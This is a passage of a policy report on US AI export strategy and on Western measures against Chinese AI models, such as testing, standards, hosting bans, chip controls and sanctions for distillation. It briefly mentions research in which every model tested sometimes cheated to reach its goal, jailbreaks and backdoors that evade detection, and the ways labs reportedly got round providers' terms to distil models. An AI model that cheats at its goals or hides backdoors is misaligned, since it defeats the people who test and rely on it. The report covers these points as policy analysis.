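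Control is a harder problem, because the programme's supporters value some of the things that buyers fear. The Washington Examiner article argues that a country that builds its hospitals or power grid on American AI also adopts American standards, and that the choice becomes almost impossible to reverse. This argument is attractive in Washington, but it could give an Indonesian official a reason not to buy.

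IFP acknowledges that "most countries want American technology, but not American dependency." Yet it recommends cloud services run by American companies, partly because they create long-term dependence and let the provider cut off access. To reassure buyers, it suggests putting data centres in the buyers' countries, giving them tools to test models themselves, and using confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. These measures would help with privacy, but none would keep a service running if the US government ordered the provider to stop.

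American officials have also sent mixed messages about sovereignty. When the call for proposals opened, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share a "trusted, sovereign AI stack", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). About two months later Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

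The Commerce Department's export controls make the programme harder to sell. IFP named Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as examples of priority markets. Yet three days after announcing its menu, the department introduced its licence rule for advanced chips going to countries including Brazil and Indonesia. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower export status.

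Because the rule exempts American companies, it steers Indonesian buyers towards renting computing power from them. Renting lowers the risk of smuggling but gives the buyers the least control.

### Carnegie's proposal for finance and tailored applications

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed a more selective programme that would concentrate on a few large markets, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and link data centres to services their governments need, such as health care or education. Nigeria had more than 19,000 technology start-ups but no full-scale data centre run by a big American cloud company.

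Money is central to this plan because Chinese state banks offer loans along with the equipment. The two main US lenders for such deals are the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which supports foreign purchases of American goods, and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in developing countries. Carnegie wanted Congress to raise the DFC's lending limit and let EXIM make cheaper, riskier loans for data centres. From 2020 to 2023, renewable energy and wireless communications received 88 percent of the support from EXIM's programme for competing with China, leaving under 12 percent for eight other sectors, including AI.

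Congress has since raised the DFC's limit to $205 billion. Together the two lenders can commit about $305 billion over six years, according to IFP, or roughly $51 billion a year. That money has to cover roads, power stations and everything else they finance. The big American cloud companies were expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, so federal loans will hardly change their overall plans. But a federal loan could still make the difference for a single project in Lagos, because the government can take on risks that deter private lenders.

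But EXIM's leaders have signalled that up to $100 billion could go to energy and critical minerals, which would leave AI exports dependent mainly on the DFC for financing. NYU DRI's *America's AI Export Strategy* likewise calls for lenders to take more risk, and for packages to include telecoms equipment. Huawei can already offer a government a network, a data centre and a loan together.

Carnegie also advised Washington to ask for less in return. It considered a complete break with China unrealistic and suggested narrower conditions, such as secure data centres, cooperation on export controls and the removal of Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems. Even removing this equipment could be expensive, as it has been in rural America, and Carnegie doesn't explain who would pay for it in Kenya.

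Carnegie also suggested relaxing EXIM's requirement that 51 percent of a project's value be American, which exporters considered a handicap. The new programme applies the same percentage to hardware by default, but officials can set it aside.

### Western open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a buyer has downloaded it, an assurance that the packages mostly don't offer. The Carnegie Endowment recommended that whenever a Chinese lab publishes a model, American companies immediately publish one that is as good or slightly better, while keeping their very best models closed.

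In 2025 this looked like a fairly safe way to compete, because Chinese open models were well behind the American frontier. It is riskier now that Kimi K3.1 Pro can hack as well as a closed American model from June 2026, because an American company following Carnegie's strategy would have to publish a model with similar abilities. A model that only equaled Kimi would arguably add little danger, since criminals can already download Kimi. A "slightly better" model could add more, and the risk would keep rising if both countries kept trying to publish the better model.

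Western companies have released several new open models anyway. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. If those costs are per attempt, Ergo cost about an eighth as much as Opus for each task passed.

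That makes Ergo a plausible replacement for an expensive closed model. But a developer who wants open weights would compare it with Chinese models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Under the same assumptions about compression and chip rent as for Kimi K3, Large 4 would need at least four Nvidia H200 chips, compared with ten for Kimi K3. Renting four would cost about $11,500 a month, which a bank or ministry could afford but most start-ups in Kampala could not.

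Smaller models matter more to many developers in Africa and Southeast Asia, and Google's Gemma already competes well with Qwen in this category, as Sunbird AI's use of both shows. China's advantage in language coverage may be smaller than it appears. Alibaba claims that Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects, compared with 12 for Meta's Llama 4, but the Carnegie Endowment suspects that the claim is partly marketing. Qwen3's poor results in Ugandan languages before Sunbird trained it support that suspicion.

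An American company could probably win over many of these developers by regularly publishing a range of small models and paying for more text and speech data in local languages. This would cost far less than a data centre. But free models earn little for the company that makes them. Google and Amazon can recover the money through their cloud businesses, but companies that mainly sell access to closed models have less reason to try.

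### What other countries offer

Europe, Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf states also offer developing countries help with AI, though none of them can supply every layer:

| Supplier | Main offer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Global Gateway, a plan to raise €300 billion for infrastructure abroad by 2027; Mistral's models | The money also covers transport, energy, health and education |
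| Britain | Research grants for African AI, with Canada; published safety tests | Little hardware or cloud capacity of its own to sell |
| Japan | AI training for 30,000 people in Africa over three years, promised in 2025 | Few widely used models |
| India | MOSIP, free software for national identity systems, used in countries such as the Philippines and Morocco | Still building its own AI computing capacity |
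| UAE | $1 billion for AI in Africa, announced in 2025; Falcon open-weight models | Depends on American chips |

Some of these offers compare well with China's. Japan promised to train six times as many people in Africa as Xi Jinping later offered to train in the whole developing world, and in less time. The courses may differ in length and quality, though. Canada's International Development Research Centre, Britain's partner in the research grants, helped pay for Sunflower, which probably helped Ugandan farmers more than most intergovernmental declarations on AI did.

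The UAE brings money that Western governments have been slow to provide. But the Carnegie Endowment notes the UAE's links to armed groups in Libya and Sudan, and corruption and human rights allegations against Emirati infrastructure companies. Western governments could not easily present a partnership that includes the UAE as an alliance of democracies.

The Atlantic Council has proposed that democracies work together to offer developing countries an alternative to China. The idea makes sense because the democracies have such different strengths. A government in Jakarta could combine Nvidia's chips, a French model, Indian identity software and Japanese training, and would depend less on any one supplier. The United States has taken a step in this direction with Pax Silica, a group it leads on AI and chip supply chains. By June 2026, 35 countries had signed its declaration on AI, according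 to Axios, almost as many as later joined China's WAICO.

The countries involved have different aims, though. The European Union wants more technology of its own, partly to depend less on the United States, while the American programme exists to sell American technology. Indonesia might reasonably see a European offer as a third choice rather than as part of a joint Western one.

### Can buyers rely on American AI?

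On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to both models. The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers. The company presumably did this because it couldn't quickly tell which users were American. Both models returned on 1 July.

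The US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models did not exempt allies. French and Dutch politicians, from the centrist Gabriel Attal to the far-right leaders Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, called for Europe to control its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Public figures in Britain and Canada also raised concerns, and several described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

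Reactions in third countries varied more. Kenyan officials took the order as a warning. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, told Axios it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology. He described his country's goal as "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. The UAE has more reason to be patient than Kenya because it has negotiated access to large numbers of American chips.

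Former American officials were more worried. Saif Khan, who used to advise the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin". Daniel Remler, formerly of the State Department, said the AI industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy.

The interruption lasted 19 days. A typical cloud contract promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, which allows less than nine hours of failure a year. A hospital or tax office could not accept a 19-day gap without a backup. The damage was probably small, because the models were only days old, few customers can have built anything important on them, and the order did not affect Anthropic's older models. Its main effect was to show buyers that the US government could cut them off, even in allied countries.

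Defenders of American AI can reply that buyers have few alternatives of the same size or quality, so an American supplier that might one day stop selling to them can still be more useful than one with little to sell. On 23 November Washington agreed to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That is about 150 times the number Huawei offered Egypt. American companies also accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, according to IFP.

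The case for Western exports is strong for chips. Huawei has not yet shown that it can fill a large foreign order, and American chips that a buyer has already installed keep working if Washington stops new shipments, although repairs and expansion become harder. The case is also strong for customers who need the most capable models, since Chinese labs don't offer models as capable. China is also not a fully dependable supplier, because its government is drafting its own export controls.

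It is weak for ordinary work that a downloaded model can do, since neither government can take the copy away. American open-weight models such as Gemma and Ergo would therefore reassure these customers more than a promise from Washington not to repeat the June order, because a later administration could break that promise.

Many buyers can also protect themselves without changing suppliers. A ministry could use a closed American model for difficult work and keep an open model ready to take over essential tasks if service is interrupted. It would have to test the backup regularly and accept worse answers while relying on it. At present the most capable backup is usually Chinese, so each new American restriction gives customers another reason to install a Chinese model, even if they keep paying for an American one.

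## Should Western governments test, restrict or ban Chinese models?

Quick public testing has the strongest case, because it costs little and a ministry in Nairobi can use the results as easily as one in London. Keeping Chinese apps off government devices is also easy to defend. The case for a general ban is weak, because nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded, and criminals would ignore the ban. Restricting chip exports may delay the next Chinese models, though it also burdens data centres in Southeast Asia.

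The table lists the main measures from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public tests within 72 hours of a release | Proposed |
| American testing standards | Proposed; they would be voluntary at first |
| Bans on government devices | In force in several countries, mostly against DeepSeek |
| Bar on Chinese models in US federal contracts and critical infrastructure | Recommended by two House committees in November |
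| Bar on American companies hosting Chinese models | The power exists; no known use against a model |
| Entity List | Zhipu listed since January 2025 |
| Licences for renting chips abroad to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | In the final text of the defence bill, awaiting votes |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened; none known |

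### Testing within 72 hours

In June 2026 Remler proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department had published three assessments by then, all weeks or months late.

Most of the delay came after the testing. Remler, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

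British and American testers showed in July that they could move faster, when they assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but they covered only hacking. Three days is long enough to run existing tests but too short to design attacks for a particular model, the kind that got through GLM-5.2's defences. A fast report would need a slower follow-up, or buyers might put too much trust in a good early result.

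Remler estimates that CAISI could do this work and the rest of its job for $60 million a year. The United States has set aside roughly $5 billion to remove Chinese telecoms equipment, which would fund CAISI at that level for about 80 years.

Remler also wants the State Department to meet monthly with a core group of allies, and close partners to test models together. The United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network. Its founding members include Kenya and Singapore, which could press for tests in Swahili or Malay. Remler proposes adding India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan, chosen because they are allies and not because they are likely to buy Chinese AI.

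The main objection to a programme aimed at one country's models is that it will look political. Chatham House argues that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how to govern it, and points to British research in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal. Remler has the opposite complaint, that UK AISI's published tests covered only American systems until 2026. Running the same tests on every major model would answer both objections.

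### Turning tests into standards

As a next step, Remler proposes that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, work with American developers to define a trustworthy model, a standard that models from any country could meet. It would set limits on how easily attackers can jailbreak or hijack a model, on backdoors, and on how closely the model follows a foreign adversary's political line.

NIST's standards are voluntary unless another body makes them binding. For example, American defence contracts now require contractors to follow NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which began as voluntary advice. Remler expects cloud companies to adopt the model standards first, because large customers and auditors will ask for them, and expects federal buyers to follow.

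Such a standard could affect Kenya even if Kenya didn't adopt it. If Amazon dropped models that failed, it would probably do so for customers everywhere, including start-ups in Nairobi.

Remler predicts that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. A standard that American companies help to write and all their Chinese competitors fail will look like a trade barrier to officials in Jakarta. The political criterion makes this worse, since China's safety benchmarks also grade models on politics. Remler is also too confident that testers can measure backdoors. Current methods find some of them but have failed when the attacker planned for the search.

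### Disclosing which models are in a product

Anysphere, which sells the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The two House committees that investigated the company want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from.

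Labels would be useful even without good public test results, although Remler considers them meaningless in that case. When researchers find a serious flaw in one version of Qwen, a bank needs to know whether its software contains that version, and it could find out immediately from a list of the models in the software. Banks in Lagos and Jakarta that buy American software would also benefit, without Nigeria or Indonesia having to pass a law. But when a model comes from a long chain of derivatives, even the seller may not know its full ancestry.

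### Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive work

Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic have banned DeepSeek's services from government devices or public bodies, and several South Korean ministries have blocked them. These bans mainly aim to stop officials sending data to China. The Czech cyber security agency's 2025 warning therefore exempted open DeepSeek models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. Any third country could adopt a ban with the same exemption at almost no cost and still run DeepSeek or Qwen on its own machines. But such bans don't prevent censored answers or insecure code, which the downloaded models also produce.

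The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China would go further. Their November report, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) identifies as "Beijing's AI Playbook", groups 12 recommendations under five aims: build an American alternative, know which models are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying of American models, and set lasting rules with allies.

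Besides the bill of materials, the committees propose an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. IANS reports that the committees also want more scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese labs.

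Much of this would affect other countries only indirectly. For example, depending on how Congress wrote the rule, an American contractor on a federally funded farming project in Uganda might be unable to use Sunflower, because Sunbird built it on Qwen.

The committees mainly argue that the United States waited too long to remove Huawei's equipment and is about to repeat the mistake with Chinese models. Their own evidence supports this only in part. DoorDash told them that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace Chinese models in most of its other uses almost immediately. This is a reason to be careful about deeply embedded systems, but it does not suggest another removal programme lasting years. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending users'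 data to China.

The committees also cite an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have protected them, so the attack is a better argument for the committees' proposals on sharing information and strengthening defences than for such a ban.

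Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money upfront. This seems too sweeping for a delivery app like DoorDash, which has a reason to protect its own business. It is more convincing for an electricity company, whose customers would suffer most of the harm from a failure and can't easily change supplier.

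### Barring American companies from hosting Chinese models

The Commerce Department could act without a new law, because its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme can prohibit technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Remler suggests using the programme to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs, and gives two precedents.

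In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that antivirus software has deep access to a user's computer. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. The equivalent for AI would be banning the models of a single developer, such as Moonshot, because of its ties to Chinese security services.

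In January 2025 the department banned any technology for connecting cars to the internet that a company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction had designed, developed or supplied. A similar rule for AI would define which models, developers and uses to restrict. Remler would base those definitions on published test results, partly so that the rule could survive a court challenge.

Both precedents fit DeepSeek's API better than a downloaded model, because antivirus software and connected cars keep exchanging data with their suppliers, while model weights on Amazon's servers do not contact their developer. A category rule would also have to define when a model stops being Chinese. Composer 2 is an American product built on Chinese weights, and so are many of the largest open models that American organisations have published.

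If the rule covered foreign customers, a Kenyan start-up that uses Qwen through Amazon would have to find another host. It could choose one outside the United States, or pay Alibaba or DeepSeek directly. The second option would move its data from an American company to a Chinese one, which is the opposite of what Washington wants.

### Chips and the Entity List

The other way to limit Chinese models is to make them harder to build. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, which restricts what American companies can sell to it but doesn't stop anyone from using its models. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's progress, but the company has since released some of the most capable open models in the world, and two American coding tools, Cursor and Windsurf, have adopted its models.

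The rule on renting chips abroad seems to have a stronger effect. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, and the new rule could delay the model into 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people who spoke when the rule was a week old, so they are more forecasts than results.

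On 23 November Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, built on one with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. If so, the shortage of chips may have an unintended benefit for foreign users, who would need fewer chips to run it. By the same arithmetic, GLM-5.4 would fit on three Nvidia H200 chips, compared with ten for Kimi K3.

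Data centres in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. A fall this small could have causes other than the loss of Chinese clients. If the fall continued, data centre owners in Johor would lose money, while Malaysian start-ups that rent chips would save money.

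Congress is about to add three laws. The descriptions below draw on *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) and *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The entry for the Chip Security Act describes the bill as first introduced.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Little for most buyers, since the ban covers only countries of concern |
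| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where exported chips are | Data centres in Malaysia or Egypt would have to accept location checks |
| MATCH Act | Limit exports of the machines that make chips | Huawei might have fewer chips to sell abroad |

The bills are part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators released the final text on 8 December. It was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then needed votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days, with support from both parties.

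Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies had lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften these provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of putting profit before national security, while Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* for leaving the controls out to avoid harming the American chip industry. The companies' commercial interest is obvious, but so is the harm they describe, because Huawei wants to supply the chips they can't sell to China, though for now it can't make enough.

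Before Xi Jinping's planned autumn visit to Washington, CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) listed chip sales and the treatment of Chinese open models among the big decisions ahead. There is no public sign that the autumn's diplomacy led the US government to drop any of these measures. The chip rental rule took effect in November, and the three bills stayed in the defence package.

### Sanctions for distillation

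The White House accused China in April 2026 of running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In September, a joint advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had run such campaigns, collecting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models.

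American AI companies don't offer their services in China, and their terms forbid customers from using their models' answers to build a competitor. According to the agencies, the Chinese labs got around these restrictions by sending requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", spreading them over several providers so that no single company would notice, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also support the White House's accusation that Moonshot used Fable to train Kimi K3.

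The agencies call distillation the "core" of these companies' work, and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. Chinese officials defended it as standard practice in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

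The second view is more plausible. A leading model trains on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens would be a small part of the total, although a stronger model's worked answers are especially valuable in the last stages of training. The advisory's dates are also unreliable. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The copying may still have happened, perhaps for later versions.

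Training on another model's answers is common, and DeepSeek's licence lets anyone do this with R1's. But the reported Chinese defence, that this is standard practice, doesn't address the use of false accounts to do it against the owner's terms.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in the summer to sanction Chinese companies for distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act also aims to punish foreign companies that do this, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. The bill doesn't appear to have become law, and no sanctions seem to have followed Bessent's threat by early December.

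The effect abroad would depend on which company was sanctioned. Full financial sanctions on Moonshot would mainly affect the hosts that need its permission to offer Kimi K3. Sanctions on Alibaba would not affect a ministry with its own copy of Qwen, but they would be far more disruptive overall, because banks in Indonesia might refuse to process payments to Alibaba's cloud business, where GoTo runs its apps.

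American companies can also defend themselves without sanctions, and this seems to be working. One of the people who spoke to Reuters attributed part of GLM-5.5's delay to better defences against distillation. But some defences could hurt innocent customers. The three agencies advise AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers. A start-up in Kampala that shares one subscription among its staff might look suspicious, and could get worse answers without learning why.

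### The case for and against a general ban

The US administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models in July 2026. Even people who want tougher policies are wary of a ban. Remler thinks a rushed one would fail because it couldn't recall models people have already downloaded, and because without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The House committees' proposed bar would cover federal work and sensitive infrastructure, leaving most private companies free to use Chinese models.

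A ban would still stop American cloud providers from offering new Chinese models and discourage companies from building on them, so there would be less to remove later. The committees' chairmen warn against waiting five years to discover how much of the world runs on Chinese AI. Acting early is easier than acting late if Chinese models are becoming hard to replace, but DoorDash's experience suggests that most are not, at least so far.

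Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues against restrictions by comparing them to American tariffs on electric cars. High tariffs keep Chinese cars out of the United States, and according to the paper this has led to higher prices and less innovation there while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is helpful on prices, but it probably overstates how much the tariffs contributed to China's success abroad. Chinese cars are cheap in Brazil because of how China makes them, not because of American tariffs. An American ban on Qwen would likewise do little to change what developers in São Paulo download.

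Brookings also questions the security argument. Anyone can inspect open weights, and Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 to analyse July's break-in because Claude had refused much of the work. A ban would take that option away from defenders. But Brookings goes too far in claiming there is "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat, given what testers have found about hacking and weak refusals. A stronger argument against a ban is that these dangers come mostly from people who would break it.

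Chatham House recommends that Britain stay out of any American ban on Chinese models. Joining one would hurt British firms that can't afford the largest American labs' prices. The venture capital firm a16z estimates that about 80 percent of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones, but that figure covers only start-ups that have already chosen open models, so it overstates the share of British companies a ban would affect. The price argument is stronger for Kenya and Uganda, where developers have less money and fewer alternatives.

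Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." His position is self-interested, because Nvidia sells chips to the companies that host these models and profits whichever country's model they run. But many third-country developers who do not lobby Washington have reached the same conclusion.

Supporters and opponents of restrictions agree that the United States needs better open models of its own. The House committees made this their first recommendation, and Brookings expects the world to adopt American models if they are as good as the Chinese ones. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

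A ban could also lead China to retaliate, as Brookings warns. China threatened the European Union with economic retaliation in the spring of 2026 over plans to ban Chinese telecoms equipment, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). China could respond to an AI ban by stopping its labs from publishing the weights of their best models, and its draft export rules would give it a procedure for doing so. A lab can't publish weights for everyone except Americans, so developers in Kenya and Indonesia would lose access too.
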